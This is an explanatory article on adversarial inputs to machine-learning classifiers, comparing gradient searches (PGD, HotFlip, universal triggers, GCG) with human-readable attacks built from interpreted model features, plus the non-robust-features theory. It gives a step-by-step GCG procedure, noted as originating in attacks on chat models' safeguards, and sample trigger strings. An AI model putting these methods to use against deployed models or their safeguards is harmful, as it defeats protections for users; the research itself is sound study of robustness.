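# Human-readable adversarial text built from interpreted features, compared with gradient-based attacks

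## What is an adversarial input, and what makes one human-readable?

An adversarial input is one built to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer where a careful person would not. Most of the research concerns classifiers, models that sort inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as positive or negative for a movie review, or zero to nine for a handwritten digit. According to a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST (2025), researchers were already fooling simple spam filters in 2004. In 2013, two groups independently showed that they could find adversarial inputs for neural networks by using the model's gradients.

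Gradient methods are still widely used, but on text they tend to produce strings that no person would write. A person can instead study what the parts of a model respond to, work out which properties of the input it relies on, and write an input that exploits them and can still be an ordinary sentence.

### From a review to a verdict

"Great character interaction." is a complete entry in a well-known dataset of movie-review sentences, where it is labeled positive. A sentiment classifier first splits it into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. This entry might have four tokens, counting the full stop. The classifier then replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers (often a few hundred) that it learned in training for every token in its vocabulary. After that, it works only with those numbers.

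The model's layers combine the embeddings into two numbers called logits, one for each class. The model predicts the class with the larger logit. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. If the logit for positive is 2 and the logit for negative is −1, the probability of positive is e² / (e² + e⁻¹), or about 95%.

The loss is a single number that measures how badly the output fits a given label. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that label. In the example, the loss is about 0.05 for "positive" and about 3.05 for "negative".

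The gradient is the list of derivatives of the loss, one for each number that could change. During training, developers take the gradient with respect to the model's weights and adjust the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the input, to find which small change to the embedding of "Great" would most quickly make "negative" more likely. A gradient-based attack is a search that uses this information to choose its changes. Liu, Du and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* that people who want to explain a prediction often compute much the same gradient, because its largest entries mark the parts of the input that matter most to the answer.

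An attacker can change an image by shifting each pixel slightly in the direction the gradient indicates. Text is made of discrete tokens, with no continuous range of values between "great" and another word, so a search over text has to replace whole tokens and use the gradient to guess which replacements are worth trying.

### The true label

An input is adversarial only if the model's answer differs from the true label, meaning the answer a careful person would give to the input after any change. Suppose someone changes the review to "Great character interaction, terrible film" and the classifier switches to negative. The changed review is not adversarial, because a careful reader would mark it negative too.

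An automated search has to guard against changing a review's true label, since words like "terrible" are the easiest way to flip a prediction. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) searched for words to put in front of reviews. They excluded a list of sentiment words to avoid results such as "amazing" in front of a negative review. Other edits clearly leave the label unchanged, such as turning "This movie is great!" into "This movie is gr8!", an example from the instructions for human annotators in *RedHerring Attack* (2025).

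Most edits are harder to judge. Researchers working with images usually avoid the problem by making changes too small to see, but Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that two different texts are never indistinguishable. They examined TextFooler, a program that swaps words for near-synonyms until the classifier's label changes. It changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction", which switched the label to negative. A reader would find the new wording odd, but would hardly take it for a bad review. TextFooler also changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier labelled that negative, and a human reader might too. When Morris and colleagues tightened the program's rules on meaning and grammar to match human judgement, the share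 of reviews on which it succeeded fell from over 80% to under 20%, because much of its earlier success had come from edits that people would not accept.

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 people to classify reviews, including some altered by nine word-swapping programs. The participants placed 28.14% of the altered reviews in a different class from the original. They also disagreed with the official label on 11.22% of the untouched reviews, so only roughly 17 points can be attributed to the alterations. People agreed with the original label only 55.4% of the time for two of the programs, little better than chance, but 85.9% of the time for TextFooler, which was not statistically different from the rate for untouched text.

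This is compatible with the earlier study, where people gave TextFooler's edits only 3.28 out of 5 for preserving meaning. A review can lose much of its meaning and still be recognisably favourable, and the correct sentiment label depends only on whether it is favourable. An edit can also keep the meaning but change the correct label. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English, where swapping "why" for "wherefore" would have this effect.

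Asking people is slow, so some researchers have a language model check instead. The model makes mistakes even on unaltered text. In *LBA* (2026), GPT-4o correctly labeled 91.5% of the original movie reviews.

The model's answer has to be judged against the label that is correct after the edit, because an edit can change the correct label and leave the model wrong. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) studies inputs where a small edit changes the right answer but not the model's answer. Looking only for changed predictions would miss these inputs.

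Automatic scoring has a related weakness, since it normally compares the model's answer with the label from before the change. This is harmless when the change puts gibberish in front of a movie review. It is less safe in natural language inference, where the model gets two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). Wallace and colleagues found that putting the word "nobody" in front of the hypothesis makes one model answer "contradiction" on 99.43% of the pairs labeled as entailment. A person may well read "nobody" as a denial, in which case "contradiction" is arguably correct for some of those pairs.

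### Access, reach and measurement

An attacker's options depend on what they can see of the system. NIST calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, black-box if they have little or none, and grey-box if their knowledge is in between. A black-box attacker may still be able to send inputs and see the outputs. Computing a gradient directly requires the model's weights, so the basic gradient-based attack is white-box. Working from a model's internal features also starts with white-box access, because finding those features requires looking inside the model.

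A black-box attacker can achieve a lot by trial and error. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a teaching text, shows how to fool a small digit classifier using only its outputs. The method starts from an image of a 6 that the network recognises correctly and makes small random changes, aiming for an image that looks like an 8 and still fools the network.

Some attacks work on only one input. Swapping "Great" for "Gargantuan" works on that review but may do nothing elsewhere. A universal attack is a single change that works on most inputs. Liu and colleagues write it as a perturbation *v* for which f(*x* + *v*) ≠ f(*x*) for most inputs *x*, where f is the model. In text, it is usually a trigger, a short sequence of words or tokens that pushes a model to one answer when added to many different inputs. Once someone has found a trigger, anyone can use it without access to the model's internals.

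Papers on per-input attacks usually report the attack success rate, the share of inputs for which the attack finds an edit that works. Papers on triggers more often report the classifier's accuracy with and without the trigger. If accuracy falls from 86.2% to 29.1%, the trigger's success rate is at least 66% on the inputs the classifier originally got right.

An attack transfers if it also works on a model other than the one it was made on. Transfer matters most when the target is closed, because the attacker can train a similar model, find a white-box attack on that model, and try the same attack on the target.

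The common automatic measure of readability is perplexity, which is higher when a text is harder for a language model to predict. The model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. Perplexity is e raised to the average negative natural logarithm of these probabilities. For example, a text has a perplexity of 20 if the model gives every token in it a probability of 1/20.

Language models assign a low loss to fluent text, but text with a low loss may not make sense. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2020) presents a gradient search that produces more natural triggers. On the inference task, GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, gave the paper's eight-word triggers a lower average loss per token than it gave the real sentences. One of those triggers, "the man drowned in hospital and died in", stops in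 the middle of a phrase.

### Neurons, features and descriptions

Each layer of a neural network consists of neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and passes on one number, its activation. In many networks that number is zero unless the sum is positive, so a neuron is either active or inactive on a given input.

Sometimes a short description fits a neuron's behaviour. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) wrote a program that looks for such descriptions by comparing the set of inputs that activate a neuron with the set that fits a candidate description. In a language-inference model, it matched one neuron to the presence of "nobody" in the hypothesis, with a few exceptions. The match is loose, as the inputs in both sets made up 46.5% of the inputs in at least one.

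Many neurons have no single description. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons of an image classifier by hand and judged that 31% of them responded to at least some unrelated things. For this reason, researchers often work with features instead. A feature is a property of the input that a model represents internally, in one neuron or as a direction across many. For example, in a layer with three neurons, the activations on any input are three numbers, which fix a point in three-dimensional space. A feature might correspond to the diagonal direction along which the first two neurons rise together, and the further the point lies in that direction, the more active the feature. Because there are more directions than neurons, a network can use them to store more features than it has neurons, which *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) and other work call superposition.

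Researchers can find such directions with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. In *A Preliminary Investigation Into Interpretable Adversarial Attacks Through Feature Interference in Superposition*, a draft from the security firm NCC Group, Wilkinson and Anley look at one with about 65,000 features for Google's Gemma 2 models. About 20 of those features are active at a time.

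The features in the dictionary start without labels. A feature becomes an interpreted feature when a person or a program writes a description of what activates it. A feature-derived attack is an adversarial input that someone writes from such a description, without a gradient search over the input.

### Two meanings of "interpretable"

Liu and colleagues adopt a definition of interpretability as the ability "to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". For an adversarial input, explaining and presenting are different things. *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries Are Interpretability Tools* uses "interpretable" for image changes that people can perceive, which its method finds by manipulating an image generator's internal representations. Wilkinson and Anley use it for attacks whose mechanism they understand. Whether a person can read an attack is therefore separate from whether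 anyone knows why it works, and all four combinations exist.

| | The maker worked from a known feature | The maker let gradients choose |
|---|---|---|
| Reads like something a person might produce | "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", which Mu and Andreas wrote to set off the "nobody" neuron | "the accident forced the empty windows shut down", a trigger from Song and colleagues |
| Looks like nonsense or noise | The template images of two digit features added together, by Wilkinson and Anley | "zoning tapping fiennes", a trigger from Wallace and colleagues |

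The sentence about the ladies was originally "The ladies are cooking", which is entailed by the premise that three women are preparing a meal in a kitchen. Adding "Nobody but" to the front changes the correct label to neutral, because someone else could also be cooking. The model predicted "contradiction", as Mu and Andreas intended when they chose the word "nobody".

Song and colleagues' trigger is nearly English, and it cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 89.00% to 26.95%, but nothing in the trigger explains why. Perhaps "accident" has negative connotations even though it wasn't on the list of banned sentiment words. The method works without identifying a reason.

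Adding the nonsense phrase "zoning tapping fiennes" to positive reviews lowered a classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. The phrase is easy to detect because its words are rare. Song and colleagues found that they occur an average of 14 times in the review data, compared with 6,700 for the words of ordinary reviews.

The digit image is the strangest of the four. Wilkinson and Anley trained a toy classifier simple enough that they could draw the picture that most activates each feature. They added the picture for a feature of 0 to the picture for a feature of 3, and the model classified the sum as a 5, as they had predicted from the features' directions. A careful person might not name any digit in the resulting smudge, and would have little reason to call it a 5.

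Neither distinction in the table is sharp. Readability comes in degrees, and a trigger found blindly by gradient search can turn out to have a simple explanation. For example, Wallace and colleagues' search found the word "nobody" in 2019, and a year later Mu and Andreas found the same word by reading the description of a neuron.

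## How does a gradient search find an attack string?

A gradient search treats an attack as an optimisation problem. The attacker picks a number that depends on the input, usually the model's loss on some label, and changes the input step by step to raise or lower that number. Raising the loss on the true label pushes the model towards any wrong answer, while lowering the loss on a target label chosen by the attacker pushes it towards that label. For a single movie review with two possible labels, the two aims are the same.

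### Small steps on an image

Images are the easier case, because an attacker can change a pixel by a tiny amount and still have an image. The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give its update as

*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π[*x*ₜ + α · sign(∇*L*(*x*ₜ, *y*))]

Here *x*ₜ is the image after *t* steps, *y* is the true label and *L* is the loss. The gradient ∇*L* has one entry per pixel. Taking the sign reduces each entry to +1 or −1, so every pixel moves by the same small amount α in whichever direction raises the loss. If a pixel has moved more than ε from its original value, the projection Π then moves it back to that limit.

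Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, α is 0.01 and ε is 0.03. A pixel that starts at 0.50 and has a positive gradient at every step moves to 0.51, 0.52 and then 0.53. The next step would take it to 0.54, so the projection returns it to 0.53. The older fast gradient sign method moves the full ε in one step. PGD usually finds a higher loss because it recomputes the gradient after every small step.

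PGD is also dependable. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. For each image, the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers, even though the altered images were about as far apart as random points within the limit. An image therefore has many adversarial versions, and PGD finds one about as good as the rest wherever it starts. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark attack.

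An attacker could apply the same update to the embeddings of a review, but the result could not be typed as text. For example, shifting each entry in the embedding of "Great" by 0.01 almost certainly produces a list of numbers that matches no token in the vocabulary. The attacker could round to the nearest real embedding after each step, although a short step may round back to the token it started from. Wallace and colleagues tried rounding when they searched for triggers, and it converged more slowly than the method they settled on.

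### Estimating the effect of a swap

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) uses the gradient to estimate how swapping one symbol for another would change the loss, instead of using it to take small steps. Wallace and colleagues adapted this method to word embeddings.

Let *e* be the embedding of the current token and *e*′ the embedding of a possible replacement. Near *e*, the loss is roughly a straight-line function of the embedding:

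*L*(*e*′) ≈ *L*(*e*) + (*e*′ − *e*) · ∇*L*

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Since *L*(*e*) is the same for every candidate, an attacker who wants a low loss on the target label picks the token whose embedding minimizes (*e*′ − *e*) · ∇*L*.

In this example, each embedding has only two numbers. The current token is at (0, 0), the gradient there is (0.5, −1), and the loss on the target label is 1.2. The vocabulary contains three possible replacements. The last column of the table gives invented values for the result of making each swap and running the model.

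| Replacement | Predicted change in loss | True change (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 × 0.5 + 1 × (−1) = −0.5 | −0.7 |
| (−1, 0.5) | −1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (−1) = −1.0 | −0.3 |
| (2, 0) | 2 × 0.5 + 0 × (−1) = +1.0 | +0.4 |

A search that used only the prediction would choose (−1, 0.5) and reduce the loss to 0.9. A search that also tested the two most promising tokens on the model would choose (1, 1) and reduce the loss to 0.5. The gradient is still useful in the second search because it rules out (2, 0) without a test, which saves little work with three tokens but nearly all of it with 50,000.

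The prediction goes wrong because the gradient gives the slope of the loss at one point, while a swap moves to a different point. A token at (−10, 5) lies in the same direction as (−1, 0.5) but ten times as far away, so its predicted change in loss is −10. That is impossible because the loss is 1.2 and cannot fall below zero. *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (2024) describes the gradient as "by no means an accurate estimation" of the new loss, so a search has to check its candidates.

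Ebrahimi and colleagues wrote the same estimate in another form, which later searches also use. They represented each symbol as a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 for the current symbol and a 0 for every other symbol in the vocabulary. Multiplying this vector by the table of embeddings picks out the symbol's row, just as a lookup would. Unlike a lookup, the multiplication has a derivative, so the gradient has an entry for every symbol that could stand at a given position. The predicted change in loss is the new symbol's entry minus the old one's, which equals (*e*′ − *e*) · ∇*L*.

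One forward pass (running the model on the input) and one backward pass (computing the gradient) give these predictions for every position at once. Checking the swaps directly would take one forward pass for each, or 13,800 passes to find the best single change in a 200-character text with an alphabet of 70.

The original targets were news classifiers that read text character by character. In an article about Soweto, changing "mood" to "mooP" moved the prediction from World (57% confidence) to Science/Technology (95%). When Ebrahimi and colleagues let the search alter up to a tenth of an article's characters, it fooled the classifier on more than 90% of articles, even counting only wrong answers given with at least 90% confidence. The changes had little effect on human readers, whose median accuracy fell from 87.49% on clean articles to 85.71% on altered ones.

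Swapping whole words was harder, because a swap such as "good" for "bad" changes the true label. To prevent this, Ebrahimi and colleagues required the new word to have a similar embedding and the same part of speech, and they did not replace function words such as "the". With these rules, one or two swaps fooled a sentiment classifier on only 41 reviews, 2% of those it had classified correctly.

### One trigger for many reviews

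A trigger avoids part of this difficulty, because it leaves every word of the review in place and adds new ones in front. Wallace and colleagues also wanted the same few words to work on any review, so their search minimises an average:

minimise over *t*: the average of *L*(target label, *f*(*t*; *x*)) over the reviews *x*

Here *t* is the trigger, *f* is the classifier, and *t*; *x* means the trigger followed by the review. To find a trigger that makes the classifier label positive reviews as negative, the search uses only positive reviews and sets the target label to "negative".

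The attacker first chooses the trigger's length. Longer triggers work better but are easier to notice. For a three-word trigger, the search starts by putting "the the the" in front of every review in a batch. It runs the classifier on the batch and computes the gradient of the average loss at each of the three positions. It then applies the HotFlip formula to every word in the vocabulary, which for these models takes less computation than a single forward pass, and keeps the 20 best candidates for each position.

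The search then goes through the positions from left to right. At each position, it tests the 20 candidates on the batch and keeps the one with the lowest loss. After the last position, it computes a new gradient and starts again, until the trigger stops improving. With three positions and 20 candidates for each, a round takes about 60 runs of the classifier over the batch, plus one to compute the gradient.

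Keeping only the best version at each position can miss a word that would work well in combination with a later one. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several partial triggers, say the best five, and extending each of them. For sentiment, beam search made little or no difference, and Wallace and colleagues kept just one partial trigger. Testing more candidates per position improved the results greatly. The starting string hardly mattered, since searches from a token at the centre of the embedding space and from several random starts ended at similar losses.

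The three-word search found the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes", which cut accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. A single word cut it to 46% and ten words cut it to 13%, so the first word lowered accuracy more than the next nine combined. On negative reviews, "comedy comedy blutarsky" cut accuracy from 86.6% to 23.6%.

Wallace and colleagues also attacked a classifier built on ELMo, a system that computes a word's embedding from its characters and its context. ELMo has no fixed list of word embeddings, so they searched over characters, starting from "aaaa". The resulting string, "u^{b", cut accuracy on positive reviews from 89.1% to 51.5%.

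These figures depend on the ban on sentiment words. Without it, the search would probably return a word like "terrible", and we would learn nothing about the classifier because it is supposed to react to that word.

### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

Most gradient-based attacks on language models now use Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a search that Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023 in a study of chat models' safeguards. It uses the same estimate but has a different way of choosing what to test.

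Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, ran GCG against classifiers for several tasks, including movie reviews. They built the classifiers from language models of many sizes and attacked each input separately. With a positive review and "negative" as the target label, their version goes as follows:

1. Append ten arbitrary tokens to the review.
2. Run the classifier once forwards and once backwards to get the gradient of the loss on "negative". With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the one-hot gradient for the ten positions has 500,000 entries.
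3. At each position, keep the 256 tokens with the lowest entries, those predicted to reduce the loss most. This leaves 2,560 possible single-token swaps.
4. Draw 128 of these swaps at random and make 128 copies of the string, each with one token changed.
5. Run the classifier on all 128 and keep the string with the lowest loss.
6. Return to step 2 with the new string.

The method is called "greedy" because it takes the best swap in each round without looking ahead, and "coordinate" because it changes one position at a time.

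The trigger search uses one gradient to choose candidates for all its positions, then replaces the words in order. By the time it reaches the third word, the first two may have changed, leaving the third word's shortlist out of date. GCG pools the candidate swaps for every position, makes one change and then computes a new gradient. Its shortlist is also longer, with 256 tokens per position instead of 20. However, it runs 128 tests for each token it changes. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) runs GCG for 3,000 rounds to recover the text prompt behind a generated picture.

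Nearly all of the computation goes into testing. Howe and colleagues estimate that a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. On that estimate, one round is equivalent to 131 forward passes, and the gradient accounts for 3 of them, or about 2%. Trying every possible swap would take about 500,000 forward passes.

Ten rounds of GCG fooled the smallest movie-review classifier, with 7.6 million parameters, on almost every review it had classified correctly, but fooled a version with 12 billion parameters on fewer than 20% of reviews. Howe and colleagues found that, across tasks and model sizes, the success rate rises smoothly with the computation an attacker uses, with no threshold for success. A GCG attack that fails might therefore have succeeded with more rounds.

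Their word-length task is a clean example because no added string can change the true label. The classifier is given two words and must classify whether the second is longer, and it is instructed to ignore anything after the second word. For "initial" and "smooch", the correct answer is no. GCG added "PR Utt Art |ICD{61ibular" to push the classifier towards yes.

Howe and colleagues allowed sentiment words in attacks on movie reviews. One string that GCG inserted into a glowing review of *Mr. Bean* opens with "badly" and ends with "NuclotechnologyWHAT". They checked a random sample of attacked reviews by hand to confirm that the attacks had not changed the true labels.

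### Why the strings are unreadable

The loss in all these searches depends only on the probability the model gives to an answer, not on whether the string is readable. There are about 10⁴⁷ ways to choose ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, and only a tiny fraction of them are English. Unless readable strings are much better at lowering the loss, a search that ignores readability will almost never end on one.

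In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) tested whether giving GCG a readable start would avoid this. They took ordinary requests and searched for other prompts that would make a language model respond in the same way. Some searches began from arbitrary tokens and others from a sensible English prompt that GPT-4 had suggested. Both kinds typically ended in gibberish. Each swap that lowered the loss could break the grammar, and nothing in the search would repair it.

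The gibberish can reproduce a prompt's effect more closely than readable text does. For the request "Name two ways to aerate soil", GPT-4 suggested "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", and GCG produced "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno". Melamed and colleagues scored each prompt by how far the responses it would produce diverge from those to the original, where 0 means identical. GPT-4's version scored 19.4 and GCG's scored 3.7. Part of the reason is that GPT-4 left out the number, while GCG's string includes "két", which is Hungarian for "two".

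In *Inverse Language Modeling towards Robust and Grounded LLMs*, Gabrielli, Sestito and Masi (2025) ran a similar test with harmless targets. They cut a sentence in two and used GCG to look for a new opening that would make the second half more likely than the real opening did. The table gives three results for SmolLM-360M, a small language model. A lower loss means the model assigns the continuation a higher probability.

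| Continuation | Real opening | Loss | Opening found by GCG | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "British Army was divided" | "After the introduction of the Majors, The" | 11.21 | "REQU Apart British received reformsMilitaryestic Division The" | 7.19 |
| "to change the world" | "Ruiz notes that writing also has the power" | 5.91 | "Report Global feminism agenda Representatives tell Sacredixties Trying" | 4.60 |
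| "locations in the United" | "Stevens recorded and produced the album at multiple" | 5.36 | "Zo Certified Cities (. broadcastquartered Fitness Academy thirteen" | 5.13 |

The strings contain words related to their targets. The one for the British Army contains "British", "Military" and "Division", and it ends with "The", which naturally comes before "British Army". But nothing in the search favored arranging these pieces into a sentence.

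Gabrielli and colleagues tested GCG on a very small model that they had trained on children's stories. It succeeded on 95.9% of the openings it attacked, after 277 rounds on average. They scored how natural the text was by measuring its perplexity under a separate language model, Llama 3.2. The real openings averaged about 44, and the successful GCG strings averaged 17,344. An attacker who wants fluent text has to add fluency to the objective, which has its own drawbacks.

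### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the basic methods. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) treats training against PGD, HotFlip and GCG as the current standard for making language models robust. Recent work has mostly changed where the search starts, how it proposes swaps, and how much of the model it has to run.

The starting string matters more for GCG than the experience with triggers would suggest. When Melamed and colleagues compared their two kinds of starting string on 100 prompts, the search that began from GPT-4's suggestion gave the better result on 90% of them. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) reports the same problem when using GCG to find text that strongly activates a chosen feature, one that a sparse autoencoder had found in Google's Gemma 2 model. GCG's success depended heavily on the starting string,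 and parallel searches often ended with drastically different losses.

By contrast, different starts led to similar losses in PGD on images and in the trigger search. The difference may be partly due to the target. A sentiment classifier gives every review some probability of being negative, so there is nearly always a gradient to follow. A sparse feature is inactive on most text, and where small changes leave it inactive, the gradient gives no direction.

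ADAPT, the search that Cardoso and colleagues built in response, makes three changes. It starts without gradients, building several short texts from tokens that the language model rates as likely and keeping those that activate the feature most. It then improves the texts in separate groups, so that one early success does not displace the others. It also alternates between swaps suggested by the gradient, as in GCG, and swaps the language model predicts for that position; the latter need no backward pass. With ten-token texts and 25 rounds, ADAPT consistently outperformed GCG and two other searches. A run took roughly 80 seconds on one graphics processor. These results are for activating features, and ADAPT might help less with a classifier that has a smoother loss.

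The demand for faster attacks comes largely from adversarial training, in which developers repeatedly attack a model and train it on the results. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) study a version that applies PGD to the model's internal activations instead of its tokens. Activations are continuous, so PGD can change them in small steps. Even so, eight PGD steps take up about two-thirds of the training computation.

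To reduce this computation, He and colleagues run the attack on a smaller copy of the model and then apply the result to the full one. They score each neuron by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation, which estimates how much the neuron matters to the attack. They then drop the lowest-scoring quarter of the neurons in the feed-forward layers, which saves about 20% of the computation per training step. Combined with a less compute-intensive way of updating the model, this saves 29.6% on average, with a moderate loss of robustness.

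This kind of attack only works for someone who can alter a model's activations directly, such as a developer, because the altered activations may not correspond to any text a user could type. To find an actual string, the search still has to swap tokens and test them.

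## What do gradient-found attacks exploit?

A gradient search finds an input that works without showing why it works. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that attacks on image classifiers exploit real patterns in the data. Photographs contain faint patterns that correlate with the correct label. Classifiers learn these patterns because they help predict the label, and an attacker changes them to indicate a wrong one. Researchers had previously attributed adversarial inputs to overfitting or to the odd geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions.

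### Useful, robust and non-robust features

In this theory, a feature is any function that turns an image into a number, such as a score for how furry the picture looks. This definition includes patterns that no model has learned. Ilyas and colleagues scale each feature *f* to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. With two classes, the label *y* is +1 for one class (say, cats) and −1 for the other (dogs).

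A feature is useful if the average of *y* · *f*(*x*) over the data is positive, which means that it tends to be high for cats and low for dogs. A useful feature is robust if the average stays positive even when an attacker makes the worst permitted change δ to every image:

average over the data of [ min over δ of *y* · *f*(*x* + δ) ] > 0

A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. It predicts the label in ordinary images, but a small change to the image can reverse the correlation between the feature and the label.

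A made-up example shows how a pattern can be both useful and nearly invisible. Suppose an image has 3,072 brightness values between 0 and 1. They average 0.51 in cat pictures and 0.49 in dog pictures, and each value varies independently around that average with a standard deviation of 0.2. The difference is hard to see because each value's standard deviation is ten times larger. Averaging all 3,072 values cancels most of the variation and leaves a standard deviation of about 0.004, so a classifier that labels a picture "cat" whenever its average is above 0.5 is right more than 99% of the time. An attacker who can change each value by 0.03 can lower a typical cat picture's average from 0.51 to 0.48, and the classifier then labels it "dog".

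*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) shows that when a feature is a weighted sum of pixel values, an attack subtracts a fixed amount from its usefulness. One such feature, brightness, has a usefulness of 0.94 after scaling, and the attack subtracts 2.82, which leaves −1.88. Goh also looked in photographs of trucks and frogs for real features that were both useful and non-robust. None of the basic patterns in the images was both, but adding up many weak patterns produced a feature that was.

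Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using any feature that predicts the label, so it doesn't favour a tail or a pair of ears over a faint texture that predicts equally well. Adversarial training, however, penalises the classifier for relying on any feature an attacker can reverse.

### Filtering the training data

If non-robust features cause the weakness, removing them from the training data should give a classifier that resists attack without any special training. Nobody has a list of these features, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to filter them out of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

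For each training picture, say of a cat, they recorded the activations in the filter network's last hidden layer. They then took a random picture from the training set, say of a truck, and changed its pixels by gradient descent for 1,000 steps so that it produced nearly the same activations as the cat. They added the altered picture to a new training set with the label "cat". The altered picture contains whatever the filter network uses to recognise that cat. Anything left over from the truck should be useless for predicting the label, because the starting picture was chosen at random.

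Ilyas and colleagues then trained an ordinary network on the new set and tested it on the original test photographs, with and without a PGD attack. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network as the filter. In the table, ε limits the square root of the summed squared changes to all the pixel values. An ε of 0.5, spread evenly, changes each value by about 0.009.

| Training | Accuracy, no attack | Attack with ε = 0.25 | Attack with ε = 0.5 |
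|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original photographs | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original photographs | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary training, set filtered through the adversarially trained network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary training, set filtered through an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the data raised accuracy under the weaker attack from 4.49% to 48.20%. But the filtered set gave much less protection than adversarial training, and later work makes this gap look more serious. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with a limit on the change to each pixel value. The network trained on filtered data was 42.2% accurate at a limit of 3/255 but 2.0% accurate at 8/255, where an adversarially trained network was 61.6% accurate.

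Crawford and colleagues then used the network trained on filtered data as a filter. The pictures it produced looked much more like those from an ordinary network than those from an adversarially trained one. Crawford and colleagues conclude that the network had gone back to using non-robust features, which the filtered pictures still contained. The experiment shows that the training data affects how vulnerable a classifier is, but the original filter did not remove non-robust features as cleanly as its design suggests.

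### Learning from the wrong labels

The second experiment directly tests whether non-robust features are useful. Ilyas and colleagues used PGD to change each training photograph slightly until an ordinary network gave it a chosen wrong label. They then trained a new network on the changed photographs with those wrong labels. To a person, the photographs looked unchanged, so the labels seemed wrong.

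Ilyas and colleagues made one version with random wrong labels and another in which a fixed rule moved every class on by one, so that all the cats were labelled "deer". They then tested the new networks on unaltered photographs with their correct labels. They ran the same test on a version of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, reduced to nine broad classes such as dogs, birds and fish.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Nine-class ImageNet test accuracy |
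|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, labels moved by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score about 10%. With the fixed rule, a network that learned from what people can see would score even lower, because it would learn to call cats "deer" and then get nearly every real cat wrong. The network that scored 43.7% must have learned from something else that links the altered cats to real deer, and the attack had added only a small change to the pixels. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this experiment on CIFAR-10, they got 62.0% for random labels and 33.4% for the fixed rule.

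The theory also suggests why attacks transfer. Two networks trained on similar photographs are likely to learn similar non-robust features, so a change that reverses such a feature for one network should often work on the other. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on the pictures with fixed-rule labels. The original network's attacks worked more often on the kinds that learned more from those pictures.

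### How far the result reaches

The online journal Distill published several comments on the work in August 2019, together with the authors' reply, *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019).

PGD's small changes might also have contained robust features. Suppose ear shape is a robust feature, and random relabelling leaves it with no link to the new labels. An attack towards "cat" may then make the ears slightly more cat-like, which creates a weak link that a new network can learn. In *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019), Goh measured this effect with a linear classifier that could use only provably robust features. After training on the random-label set, it scored 23.5% on the test photographs, so robust features could account for part of the 63.3%. After training on the fixed-rule set, it scored 6.81%, which is below chance. Engstrom and colleagues replied that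 they had designed the fixed-rule set to avoid this problem. Its robust features match the old class, and the attack's changes are too small to alter that.

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrong labels on unaltered pictures. Wallace trained a network briefly, ran it on the 50,000 training photographs, and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong, labeled with its wrong answers. A new network trained only on these scored 49.7% on the test set. Wallace attributes this to distillation, in which the wrong labels carry information about the first network, from which the second network partly reconstructs the first.

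The reply accepts this description but disputes that it is a rival explanation. Suppose the first network links green backgrounds with frogs and therefore labels a horse in a field "frog". A second network trained on this wrong label will also link green with frogs, which helps it classify real photographs of frogs. Copying a network's features produces a good classifier only if those features were already good.

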